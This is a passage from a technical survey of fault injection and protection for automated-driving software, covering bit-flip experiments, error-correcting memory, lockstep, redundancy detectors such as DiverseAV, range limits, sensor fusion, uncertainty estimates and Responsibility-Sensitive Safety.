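Of the faults injected into 1,000 randomly chosen weights, 5.9% made Learning by Cheating crash, compared with 14% of those injected into the 50 highest-ranked weights. In OpenPilot, the share of runs with a hazard rose from 2.6% to 22.7%, but the share with an accident rose only from 0.1% to 0.5%, because the software often returned control to the driver. OpenPilot's planner also raised its alarm less often for faults in the top 50 weights (4% of runs) than for random ones (20%), apparently because the outputs were wrong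 but plausible enough not to trigger it.

Random injection was thus useful on Learning by Cheating, unlike on Apollo and DriveAV. This is probably because the corrupted weight stayed in place for the whole run and the program steers from a single front camera, with no second sensor to correct it.

The effect of a flip also depends on the bit's position. In the usual 32-bit format, a number consists of a sign, an exponent for its order of magnitude and a mantissa for its digits. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes a weight of 0.5 by 0.00000006, while flipping the first bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38. In the tests by Schmedding and colleagues, single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards and those in the mantissa the fewest.

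Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, extended the search to which bit to flip and when. They flipped candidate bits one at a time in OpenPilot's 100 highest-ranked weights and kept the flip that pushed the predicted trajectory furthest in a chosen direction, such as forward or to the left. Then they repeated the search for a second bit. In the simulator, they activated the faults when the car already had little safety margin, for example when it was gaining on the vehicle ahead with less than about 2.5 seconds between them.

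Of 400 runs with such faults, 85.5% ended in an accident. With the same bits but random timing, 80.5% did, so the choice of bits contributed far more than the choice of moment. (The random times already lay in a risky part of the drive, however.)

Zhao and colleagues report that their search produced 29.56 times as many hazards as the best competing method, and conclude that the Taylor ranking alone is largely ineffective. The comparison is not quite fair, because their version of the competing method flipped only sign bits (turning 0.5 into −0.5, for example), while their own search could also choose exponent bits. This may explain why the top 50 weights produced almost no hazards in their tests but many in Schmedding and colleagues' tests. The two flips in Zhao and colleagues' search can also lie in different weights, and if these weights are in separate memory words, ordinary error-correcting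 memory would repair both.

An attacker could use the same search to choose which bits to flip. Defenses against deliberate and accidental flips belong with the other protective measures inside a channel.

### FaultGene and the cost of writing tests

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write the test scenarios. The tests are "hardware-in-the-loop", meaning that the driving software runs on the kind of small computer a car might carry, while a workstation simulates the road and sends camera images. The faults include delayed or dropped camera frames, misaligned sensors and bit flips in processor registers.

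An engineer gives the language model an ordinary driving scenario, written as a short program, and a description of the fault's type, timing and severity. The model rewrites the scenario to include the fault's effects, while keeping the road and the other vehicles. To train the model, Yuan and Kurdahi had it write tests for 600 combinations of scenario and fault, compared the resulting drives with hand-built versions, and sent back corrections until the drives matched.

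For a driving system with separate modules, 96% of the programs generated for 200 new combinations compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end. So 89% were usable tests, compared with 55% without the extra training. The generated tests also reproduced the main pattern of the hand-built ones, though not the exact figures. When the system lost 10% of its camera frames, it completed 55% of the overtaking maneuvers in the hand-built tests and 62% in the generated ones, while vehicle following hardly suffered in either.

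In both sets of tests, bit flips did the most damage in the control software and the least in perception. This is consistent with the Apollo results, where the throttle and the controller input were prominent among the critical faults. A wrong control command goes almost directly to the wheels, whereas software later in the pipeline can still correct a wrong detection.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts the preparation for one type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes, a factor of 72. But every test still has to run on the hardware in real time, so the total for a campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault falls from 440 hours to 203, a factor of 2.16. The estimate leaves out the work on the training examples. The engineer also still has to specify what goes wrong and when, because FaultGene does not search for dangerous faults. A method like the Bayesian search could be used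 to select them.

### Injecting wrong perceptions

None of the bit-flip campaigns covers a healthy detector that misses a cyclist. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) presents a framework that imitates such output insufficiencies by changing the world model just before the control software receives it. The paper calls these false perceptions "hallucinations". The test does not depend on what causes them. A late world model, for instance, could come from a fault or from an overloaded processor.

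In their scenario, an automated car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, through a stream of five cars that come from the left and have the right of way. They ran it 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with the injection switched on. The odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) were about 3.1 times as high with the injection on.

| Injected error | What the program does | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
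|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | deletes one of the crossing cars | 5.2 |
| Blind region | deletes all cars in a strip 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | rotates the perceived positions by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | adds a car that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Latency | delays the world model by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | misstates all distances by the same random proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

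These averages combine very different effects. A rotation of 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference. Deleting or duplicating the third car reduced collisions. Many of these effects depend on where the other cars came from and how fast they drove, so the ranking may not hold at another intersection.

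Nascimento and colleagues also report that the injection reduced the average minimum distance to the other cars from 8.62 to 7.02 meters. This result is doubtful. In the runs with permanent errors, the program decided at random, once at the start, whether to activate the error, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so only about 18% of these runs can have contained an error. Even if the cars had touched in all of those, the average distance would have fallen by at most 1.57 meters, which is less than the reported drop. Something else must have differed between the two groups of runs.

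The collision figures are more credible, because the odds of a collision did not change significantly at activation probabilities of 1% and 5% but rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. If anything, the figures understate the danger of an error that does occur, since many runs in the injection group had no errors.

### What simulation leaves out

Fault injection assumes that a fault has occurred and does not measure how often faults occur. The expected number of hazards per hour is the number of faults per hour multiplied by the share of faults that are hazardous, and a targeted search measures neither. The 85.5% accident rate that Zhao and colleagues report is for faults in bits they selected for causing accidents, injected at moments they also selected.

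The simulations are also simpler than real driving. Jha and colleagues calculated stopping distances without accounting for skidding, slopes or weather. No vehicle followed the automated car in their scenarios, so a fault that caused hard braking could not lead to a rear-end collision. Nascimento and colleagues used a deliberately simple control program and a single intersection. A more capable planner might detect that a car had vanished from one frame to the next.

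Timing is another gap. On real hardware, programs compete for the processor and their results arrive at slightly irregular intervals, which a pure simulation may not reproduce. FaultGene's tests capture these delays in the driving computer, but the language model does not yet account for them when it writes a test.

Many simulation programs do not inject faults. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) finds that the earlier reports it reviews deal mainly with normal driving, and it adds fault injection to the simulator of an automated racing car.

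A fault injection campaign may not test how the car reacts to the most obvious faults. When a bit flip crashed or froze DriveAV, Jha and colleagues assumed that a backup system would take over, but they did not simulate the takeover. Only a campaign on several channels can test it.

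## Protecting one channel against faults

When a fault crashes a program, the car can detect the crash and switch to a backup. Silent data corruption is harder to handle, because the hardware delivers a wrong result without an error message.

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, measured how often each happens. They injected faults into Learning by Cheating, the research program from the previous section, while it drove through three risky simulated scenes. Transient faults in the main processor crashed or froze the software in 41% of runs and permanent faults in 73%, but none caused an accident. Faults in the graphics processor crashed it less often (8% and 16%), but in 37 of 3,039 runs the car had an accident or strayed at least 2 meters from its normal course. This program uses the main processor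 for little more than loading the network, so a system that plans trajectories on that processor would probably be more vulnerable to silent errors.

### How rare failures have to be

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. According to Jha and colleagues, ISO 26262 requires the main chip of an automated car at the highest safety grade to have a residual rate below 10 FIT, or less than one failure in 100 million hours. At 10 FIT, a million cars each driven an hour a day would have three or four such failures a year in total.

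"Residual" means remaining after the protective measures have acted. If a chip without protection would fail at 1,000 FIT, the measures have to catch 99% of those failures, a share called the diagnostic coverage. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PEEK*, put the required coverage at 90% for grade B and 97% for grade C. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls diagnostic coverage "often the deciding factor" in whether a chip complies. The measures also have to be fast, because the car has only milliseconds to react before a fault becomes dangerous.

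A FIT target concerns only random hardware faults, not software bugs.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word of data, typically 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular subset of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When a data bit flips, the check bits for the subsets that include it no longer match the data. The pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit, so the memory controller can correct it. The controller can also detect two flipped bits, but it can't locate them.

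Three bit flips in the same word can look like a single flip, and the controller may then flip a fourth bit that was correct while trying to repair the error. Schmedding and colleagues compared different kinds of flips in Learning by Cheating and found that triple flips caused more hazards than double flips.

The main gap, however, is that the check bits protect a number only while it is in memory. If a faulty adder produces 76 instead of 12, the memory will store 76 unchanged. Jha and colleagues point out that typical chips leave their compute units, pipelines and small memories without such protection, because the extra circuitry is worthwhile only for large arrays.

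Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, studied the faults that get through this gap. They simulated the circuits of an NVIDIA data-center graphics processor with error-correcting memory, held single points in its logic permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs, using more than three million simulator hours. About 28,000 cases ended in a hang or a detected error and about 25,000 in silent corruption, so nearly half of the faults with any visible effect produced wrong results without warning. Of the corrupted values, 51% were zeros and 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number", the special values that software checks often test for.

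The chip was not a driving computer, and the faults were all permanent, so these shares may not carry over to cars. They still cast doubt on fault injection campaigns that flip a single bit, since single flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors here. Silent corruption also occurs in real hardware. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of computing on encrypted data, cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that it still affects their processors despite extensive testing. A data center can repeat a suspicious calculation on another machine, but a moving car has little time to do so.

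### Lockstep and its cheaper relatives

Lockstep constantly compares two cores running the same program, and so also detects faults in their arithmetic. Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024), in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*, count it among the few techniques that detect both corrupted data and hangs. It misses software bugs and wrong inputs because they affect both cores alike. A voltage dip might also disturb both in the same way, so designers often run one core slightly behind the other to make the dip hit them at different points in the program.

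Lockstep takes more than twice the area and power of a single core, according to Wang and colleagues. Manufacturers therefore use it mainly in small cores, such as Arm's Cortex-R52, though it is also used in large driving chips. S&P Global (2025) reports that Renesas's R-Car X5H uses pairs of cores in lockstep to detect failures. Faults on the connections between the cores and the rest of the chip need separate measures. Arm's *Functional Safety compute for the Software-defined Vehicle* advertises interface protection up to grade D.

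Comparing two cores can reveal a fault, but a third is needed to outvote the faulty core. *Trikarenos* (2024) describes a three-core chip that corrects errors this way and then needs up to 700 clock cycles to bring the cores back into step. At 100 million cycles a second, that would be up to 7 microseconds.

A cheaper design pairs one fast core with several small checker cores. The fast core runs the program, saves its register contents at intervals, and records every value it exchanges with memory. The small cores then re-run the segments between snapshots, several at a time, and compare the results. Earlier versions did not check the operating system. Wang and colleagues found that this pushed coverage below 90% for nearly all the embedded programs they tested, so they would qualify only for the lowest grade, suitable for the car's entertainment system.

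Checking the operating system in the same way nearly doubled the running time, although the operating system accounted for only 5% of the computation, because every snapshot now had to include 347 control registers. It could also freeze the chip if the fast core was waiting for a small core to free space while the small core was waiting for data that the fast core had locked. The researchers' design, PEEK, copies only the control registers that have changed and breaks such deadlocks. It slowed the processor by 2% and detected errors within microseconds. Its added circuits enlarged the fast core by 1.8% and the small cores by 3.8%, not counting the space for the small cores themselves. The researchers tested PEEK with Linux and standard benchmark programs, not with driving software.

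### Watchdogs and control-flow checks

A watchdog is a timer that restarts a program or a subsystem unless the program resets it in time. It costs very little and detects freezes, but it misses a wrong output that arrives on time. It is also slow for traffic. If the timer allows 100 milliseconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 3 meters before the restart begins. The operating system often runs the watchdog, so one fault can disable both the watchdog and the program.

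Many freezes begin when a flipped bit in an instruction or control register makes the program jump to the wrong place in its code. Amel Solouki and colleagues observe that most protective methods target corrupted data and leave these errors relatively unaddressed.

Control-flow checks detect jumps to the wrong part of a program. In one common version, the compiler assigns a number to each block of code. The program updates a running signature as it moves from block to block and compares it with the expected value. If the program jumps into the middle of an unrelated function, the signature does not match. But if a corrupted distance value makes the program take the valid branch for "no braking needed", the signature still matches, so the check misses the error and the car does not brake. The extra instructions also take time, and Wang and colleagues consider software-based detection in general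 too slow and too incomplete for strict safety standards.

### Running the software twice

Duplicated execution works for any program. If the computer runs a module twice on the same hardware, a transient fault will almost certainly affect only one of the two results, but performance drops by roughly half. A permanent fault, such as a broken multiplier, corrupts both runs in the same way, so catching it takes a second set of hardware. According to Tung and colleagues, this usually takes twice the resources to detect an error and three times to correct it.

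Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, has a cheaper check. If C = A × B, then

(column sums of A) × B = column sums of C.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the product takes a billion multiplications and the check adds only a million. Rounding makes the two sides of the check differ slightly even on a fault-free chip, so the check needs a tolerance and misses any error smaller than that. It also does not cover the steps between matrix multiplications.

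DiverseAV, a detector that Jha and colleagues presented in 2022, avoids most of the overhead of duplication in another way. Two copies of the same driving software share one computer and take turns receiving sensor data, so each processes every second frame. Consecutive frames show almost the same street, but many of their bits differ. In real driving footage, the typical object moved 5 pixels from one frame to the next, while a typical pixel changed 8 of its 24 bits. Without a fault, the two copies therefore compute similar steering, throttle and brake commands. A transient fault disturbs only one copy, while a permanent fault disturbs both, but usually in different ways because the faulty circuit processes different data for each.

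A statistical detector, trained on longer drives, compares the two sets of commands over a short rolling window. In tests, the baselines were a fully duplicated system and a detector that looks for sudden jumps in a single copy's commands.

| Detector | Share of dangerous faults it detected | Share of its alarms that concerned dangerous faults |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Full duplication, comparing commands | 0.84 | 0.18 |
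| Jumps in the commands of one copy | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The fully duplicated system raised four or five unnecessary alarms for every useful one, because it reacted to small differences that would not have affected the drive. Each unnecessary alarm could end a journey. Full lockstep would detect every fault, including harmless ones. DiverseAV raised no alarms in fault-free runs and typically gave well over a second of warning. It doubled memory use but raised the load on the graphics processor only from 14% to 15%. Although each copy received only half the frames, the car stayed within 50 centimeters of its usual path.

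Jha and colleagues also estimate the probability of a missed hazard at 0.001, but they calculated it by dividing 4 missed cases by 3,189 runs, nearly all of them harmless. DiverseAV missed about one in eight of the dangerous faults. There were only 37 such faults, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.95. The researchers also chose the settings that performed best on these same runs, which tends to overstate a detector's performance.

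### Repairing the fault on the spot

A detector still needs something to hand over to. Suvizi and Venkataramani (2025), in *Auto-Healer*, instead repair the perception hardware while it runs. Their design puts four copies of an image-recognition network on a programmable chip, two active and two on standby. The chip compares the active copies after every multiply-and-add step and keeps the last three checkpoints. When they disagree, it does the following:

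1. It discards the latest checkpoint and repeats the step from the one before.
2. If the copies now agree, the fault was transient and the network continues.
3. If they still disagree, the chip switches to the standby copies and uses their results to work out which copy was wrong.
4. It overwrites corrupted weights with correct ones and keeps the repaired copy as a new standby. If the logic itself is broken, it asks for maintenance.

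This took 40 nanoseconds for a transient fault and 120 nanoseconds for a permanent one, compared with 0.95 milliseconds to process an image. Power consumption rose from 5.0 watts to 5.5 watts for a transient fault and 5.8 watts for a permanent one. A flipped weight counts as a permanent fault here, and the chip repairs it.

The network, LeNet-5, is very small. It classified images of 32 by 32 pixels and used 0.35% of the chip's logic cells. Four copies plus the repair circuits used 1.91%, more than five times as much. A network that finds pedestrians in a high-resolution camera image is far larger, and four copies might not fit on the chip. The times are so short because the repair repeats a single arithmetic step. Suvizi and Venkataramani report that the chip corrected the errors in all their scenarios, but they did not test it in a driving system, and all four copies are on one chip.

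### What a range limit catches

Neural networks allow a much cheaper measure, which is to limit the values that can pass from one layer to the next. The earlier example of a flipped bit in the number 0.5 shows what such limits can do. Leaving the sign aside, a 32-bit number has the value

2^(E − 127) × (1 + M),

where 8 bits hold the exponent E and 23 bits hold the fraction M. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and M is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the number becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

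| Flipped bit in 0.5 | New value | Would a range limit react? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | no |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | yes |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20, practically zero | no |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | no |
| Top bit of the fraction | 0.75 | no |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 | no, and it is harmless |

Only one of the 32 possible flips, that of the top exponent bit, makes the number larger than 1. It is also the most destructive flip, and nearly every weight is vulnerable to it. In the networks that *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) examines, more than 99.9% of the parameters lie between −2 and 2. The top exponent bit of such a number is 0, so flipping it always increases the number's magnitude.

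Ranger, the tool that Schmedding and colleagues tested on Learning by Cheating, records the smallest and largest outputs of selected layers in fault-free runs and later clips any output outside these bounds. If a layer's output never exceeded 20 in those runs, Ranger would reduce an output of 10^38 to 20. The faulty weight and the clipped output are still wrong, but later layers can often tolerate the smaller error.

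Ranger's clipping works only if enough layers follow the faulty one. In a case study with four corrupted versions of the network, Ranger reduced the share of runs with an accident from 100% to 0% for faults in layers 10 and 30. The share stayed at 100% for a fault in layer 37 and fell only from 85% to 78% for one in layer 38. These two layers are close to the end of the network, so the clipped value goes almost directly into the planned path. In a wider test with the 500 highest-ranked weights, Ranger also helped in rain and at sunset, although its bounds came from data for cloudy weather.

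Designers can also build the limit into the network by choosing activation functions with bounded output. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, this cut the error rate after a flip of the top exponent bit from 35% to 18% or less. Almost all the remaining errors came from weights between 1 and 2, which the flip turns into "not a number". Comparisons with that value always fail, so a carelessly written limit lets it through.

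Range limits are less effective against silent corruption in the arithmetic, because half of the wrong values that Tung and colleagues found were zeros, which lie within the normal range of most layers. They also add little protection in networks that use 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers to save time and energy. A bit flip in such a network cannot produce a value as large as 10^38, and each layer already clips its output to the range of the integers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) finds that in 91% of the activation layers it tests, Ranger's bounds are the two ends of that range, so a wrong output almost never exceeds them.

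OpenPilot relies on checks outside the network instead. Most of its alarms in the fault tests meant that the planner could not find a feasible path. OpenPilot then returned control to the driver, so a car without a driver needs a different response to the same alarm.

### Skipping the code that absorbs errors

Much of the overhead of fault protection comes from protecting code whose errors would never reach the actuators. In *BRAUM* (2022), Gan, Whatmough and colleagues tried to avoid this overhead in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They first ran 14,196 fault injections on 23 of its modules over 30 days and recorded how often an error reached the actuator commands.

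Errors in the modules for object detection, tracking and sensor fusion never got through. Autoware discards a camera detection that contradicts the lidar, and it later adds the raw lidar points to the obstacle map, so the planner still avoids an object whose bounding box is missing. By contrast, the last module before the actuators passed on 80.6% of its errors. A smoothing filter next to it passed on 69.2%, because it flattened small errors but not large ones.

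BRAUM rates each module by what happens to its errors further on. A later module can mask an error completely, weaken it or let it pass. An error may reach the actuators along several paths, so the rating is

tolerance = weakest path, where each path counts as its strongest module.

If one path contains a module that masks every error and another contains only a smoothing filter, the filter determines the rating, because an error can avoid the masking module by taking the other path. Some modules mask errors only in certain situations, for example when the car is waiting and does not use the signals for driving. BRAUM predicts the state of these modules from the previous frame and recomputes the current frame if the prediction was wrong. For the module tested, the prediction was wrong 2.7% of the time.

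BRAUM does not protect modules whose errors disappear later. For the others, it compares each input and output with its average over the last 10 frames. It replaces an input that is too far from this average with a value inside the normal range, and it runs the module again if the output is too far from its average. It allows larger deviations where a later filter weakens errors.

Gan and colleagues tried this on four modules. The share of errors that got through fell from 80.6% to 8.3% in the last module before the actuators, and from 36.3% to 7.6% in the module that sets the speed. The running time was 47.2% lower than in a system that applied the output check and re-execution everywhere. The protection added 50% to the running time of the last module, but that module takes less than 0.6 milliseconds.

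Most of the remaining errors came from the protection itself. In the last module, 97.3% of the failures were false alarms, in which BRAUM replaced a real sudden change in the signal with an average of earlier values. An emergency stop is also a sudden change, so this kind of protection could delay the braking it is meant to safeguard. The study counts corrupted commands, which cannot show how often such a delay would matter, because some wrong commands are harmless and a single delayed one could cause a crash.

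The zeros for perception also depend on Autoware's design. In the intersection tests by Nascimento and colleagues, deleting a car from the finished world model made collisions far more likely, because no second source of data remained to show that the car was there. Even in Autoware, fog or glare could make one of the two sensors unusable, and errors from the other might then reach modules that BRAUM had left unprotected.

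### When somebody aims the fault

All the failure rates so far assume that faults occur at random. In a fault attack, an adversary chooses which bits to disturb and when, and can try again after a failure. A rate of 10 FIT then means little, and the useful measure is how much access, precision and time an attack would take. The targeted searches in the previous section found dangerous faults far more often than random injection did, which gives an idea of how much difference choosing the faults makes.

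Identical copies also lose much of their value, because an adversary who can disturb one copy can try the same method on the other. If both then give the same wrong answer, the comparator detects no error. Running one copy slightly behind the other protects against a single disturbance, but not necessarily against a repeated one.

Defenses that do well in tests with random faults can therefore fail. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* examines a defense called Aegis, which had forced an older attack to use up to 38 times as many bit flips. In every simulated run, the new attack reduced an image-recognition network with Aegis to guessing, after a median of 6 flips. Training the defense on the attack's flips raised the median only to 10. The simulations assumed that the attacker could place the flips ideally, which real hardware may not allow,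 and the networks did not drive a car.

The simulated attacks in BRAUM's tests change an object's class or position at random. They do not show what would happen if an adversary altered the camera and lidar results consistently or attacked an unprotected module directly.

Several measures still help:

- **Error-correcting memory** makes the attack harder, because one flip in a word no longer has any effect and two set off an alarm. Its record of corrections is useful as well. If a memory normally corrects one random error a month, three within a given minute would have a probability of about 2 in 10^15. The cause might be a failing chip rather than an attack, but in both cases the channel should stop relying on that memory.
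- **Checks with a secret key** prevent an adversary from simply changing the data and the checksum together. *SANAI* (2026) embeds keyed check bits in the weights of the network itself. Its fault model assumes that errors hit only the protected layers and spare the regions that carry the check bits, which a deliberate attacker has no reason to do. A car could also keep a clean, write-protected copy of the weights, compare at intervals and reload it after a mismatch.
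- **Voltage and clock monitors** can reveal a disturbance of the hardware before its effects reach the software. The R-Car X5H already contains a digital voltage meter.
- **Differences between copies** force the adversary to find a separate attack for each. Alternating frames, as in DiverseAV, provide some variety, but both copies still have the same weights and the same weak points. Different networks on different chips, with separate memory and power, provide more.
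- **Limits on the final commands**, such as a maximum steering rate at a given speed, work no matter which bit the adversary flipped. They stop violent maneuvers but not a gentle drift out of the lane.

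## Protecting one channel against functional insufficiencies

Most protections against faults compare a result with a second copy of it or with its normal range. If a channel misses a pedestrian in fog, neither comparison detects the error, because identical copies miss the same pedestrian and an empty street is a normal output. Measures against insufficiencies therefore have to add information that the failing component lacks, for example from a second kind of sensor or a map, or, failing that, limit what the car does when its information may be wrong.

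### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion helps most when the sensors miss different objects. Suppose that in rain a camera misses 5% of pedestrians and a lidar 2%, independently of each other. The channel misses only 0.1% of pedestrians if it accepts every object that either sensor reports, but 6.9% if it accepts only objects that both report. The stricter rule causes less needless braking, however, because two different sensors rarely report the same nonexistent obstacle. Neither rule helps in snow so heavy that neither sensor can detect objects.

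Many newer systems leave this choice to a neural network. One such network, BEVFusion, merges camera images and lidar points into a shared top-down grid and detects objects in it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) degraded one sensor at a time without retraining the network. They blurred parts of the camera images in the shapes of real lens dirt, and deleted lidar points at random. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0% to 100% and penalizes missed objects and ghost objects.

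| Input | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Lidar alone | 64.7% | 34.1% |
| Both, with the camera degraded | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| Both, with the lidar degraded | 68.5% | 50.1% |

A car with two kinds of sensor may in practice depend mostly on one. With clean data, the cameras added only 3.8 points to what the lidar achieved alone, so the fused system lost little when the camera was dirty and much more when the lidar data was thinned out.

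Random deletion is also only a rough imitation of bad weather. Fog removes distant points first and can scatter the laser beam back, creating false points that may do more harm than missing ones.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each sensor its own encoder (the part of a network that turns raw data into features), so that the others can continue if one fails. The paper compares this separation to the freedom from common-cause failures that ISO 26262 requires of redundant parts. The comparison goes too far, because all the encoders feed one shared network, and a weakness in that network affects the data from every sensor. The paper presents a concept and no experiments.

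### Detecting a degraded sensor

Fusion works better if the software can estimate how reliable each sensor currently is. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors. The camera improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or even made detection worse, because snow or rain covered parts of the lens and the network used the obscured parts of the image as if they were informative.

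Their remedy estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for every spot in the image and multiplies the camera's features there by

0.2 + 0.8 × R.

A fully blocked spot thus keeps a fifth of its influence and a clear one keeps all of it. Since no data set records which spots are reliable, the researchers derived this information in three steps:

1. They labeled each recording as clean, fully blocked or mixed.
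2. They trained a network so that camera features matched the lidar and radar features of the same place in clean images, but not in blocked ones.
3. They used the degree of match, in mixed images too, as the target for a small estimator. On the road, this estimator needs only the camera image.

Average precision rose by up to 7.4 points compared with the detectors without a camera. However, on one of the two data sets, Park and colleagues evaluated only the detection of sedans, which are easier to detect than pedestrians.

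A sensor's reliability can also differ between objects in the same scene. A lidar may return many points from a nearby van and almost none from a distant cyclist. *SARFusion* (2026) therefore chooses for each candidate object whether to use the camera, the lidar or both.

An estimator trained on rain, snow and fog may not react to something missing from its training data, such as a cracked lens, and it cannot replace lost data. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* reviews remedies from recalibration to removing radar interference and concludes that none of them solves the complete failure of a sensor.

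### Checking against the map

The information in a map does not depend on the current weather. Fu and colleagues note that a detailed map can still provide the lane's position when snow hides the lane markings. However, the car must first locate itself on the map, which can also fail in snow.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes a method for localization in fog that estimates the visibility and applies a "three-sigma" criterion. This criterion compares each measured position with a prediction from the car's previous motion. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, the software gives less weight to any measurement that differs from it by more than 30 centimeters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this affects only about 3 in 1,000 good measurements. A slow drift can escape the check,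 because each measurement differs only slightly from the one before.

Maps also go out of date. When road workers close a freeway lane with cones, as in the Waymo incidents, an ordinary map still shows the lane as open. Software that gave the map priority over the cameras would then discard a correct detection of the cones.

### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The average of their outputs is often more accurate than the output of a single network, and their disagreement is a measure of uncertainty. For example, uncertainty is low if five networks estimate the probability of a pedestrian at between 0.85 and 0.95, but if their estimates range from 0.2 to 0.9, the scene is probably unlike those in the training data.

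Networks with low disagreement can still be wrong, because they usually learn from the same images. If these images show nobody crossing in a wheelchair, all five networks may miss such a person. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but do not guarantee safety.

A cheaper method uses the scores that a single network assigns to its options. One common measure is the entropy,

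H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one option. If a planner rates two trajectories at 50% each, H is 0.69. If it rates them at 99% and 1%, H is 0.06. A planner whose perception has missed a pedestrian may well give 99% to driving straight on, and the monitor then reports almost no uncertainty.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that supervises existing driving programs, tests such a monitor. The monitor slowed the car when the scores of the candidate trajectories were too evenly spread for three updates in a row. On 160 simulated routes, many with unusual hazards, the driving program's success rate fell from 63.8% without the monitor to 46.3% with it. In one scene, the car hit a pedestrian standing in the lane because the warning did not last for three updates. In another, the monitor gave no warning when animals crossed the road.

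Uncertainty estimates can be more useful when they adjust another safeguard. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) combines an ensemble with a filter that corrects unsafe commands. When the filter had rigid safety margins, the simulated car mostly got stuck and succeeded in fewer than 13% of runs. Without the filter, the car braked as its uncertainty rose in dense traffic, but it still collided. The complete design adapts the margins to the estimated uncertainty, so it also depends on that estimate being right.

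### Planning for several futures

At the T-shaped intersection from the first section, a contingency planner would have computed one trajectory for the pedestrian staying on the sidewalk and another for the pedestrian crossing, instead of relying on the single prediction that the pedestrian would stay. Both trajectories begin with the same short stretch, which the car follows until it is clear whether the pedestrian will cross.

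The shared stretch has to leave enough room to stop. Suppose the pedestrian might step out 20 meters ahead, and the car drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its braking distance is 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 meters, so it can wait 0.75 seconds before it has to decide. Slowing to 8 m/s shortens the braking distance to 8 meters and doubles the time for observing the pedestrian to 1.5 seconds.

The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of road users. Five road users with three possible movements each produce 243 combinations, so planners have to ignore or merge most of them. This may leave the car unprepared for an unlikely movement, but the car may hardly advance in a crowd if it prepares for every one.

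Fu and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that a combination of prediction methods works better in unfamiliar situations than one method alone. But no combination can predict the path of an undetected pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues write that when perception detects an object very late, there may be no safe trajectory left to choose. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), extending safety guarantees to long plans that account for several possible futures is also an unsolved problem when perception is uncertain.

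### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

With a safety rule, a vehicle can assume limits on what other drivers may reasonably do instead of predicting their behaviour in detail. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). It translates the legal duty of reasonable care into mathematics. Its rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident when possible without causing another.

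The goal is for the car never to cause an accident, which is a weaker requirement than never being in one. On a crowded highway, a surrounded car cannot escape if another car swerves into it.

For two cars traveling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
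- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_r is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_f is the hardest braking that the rule expects from the front car.

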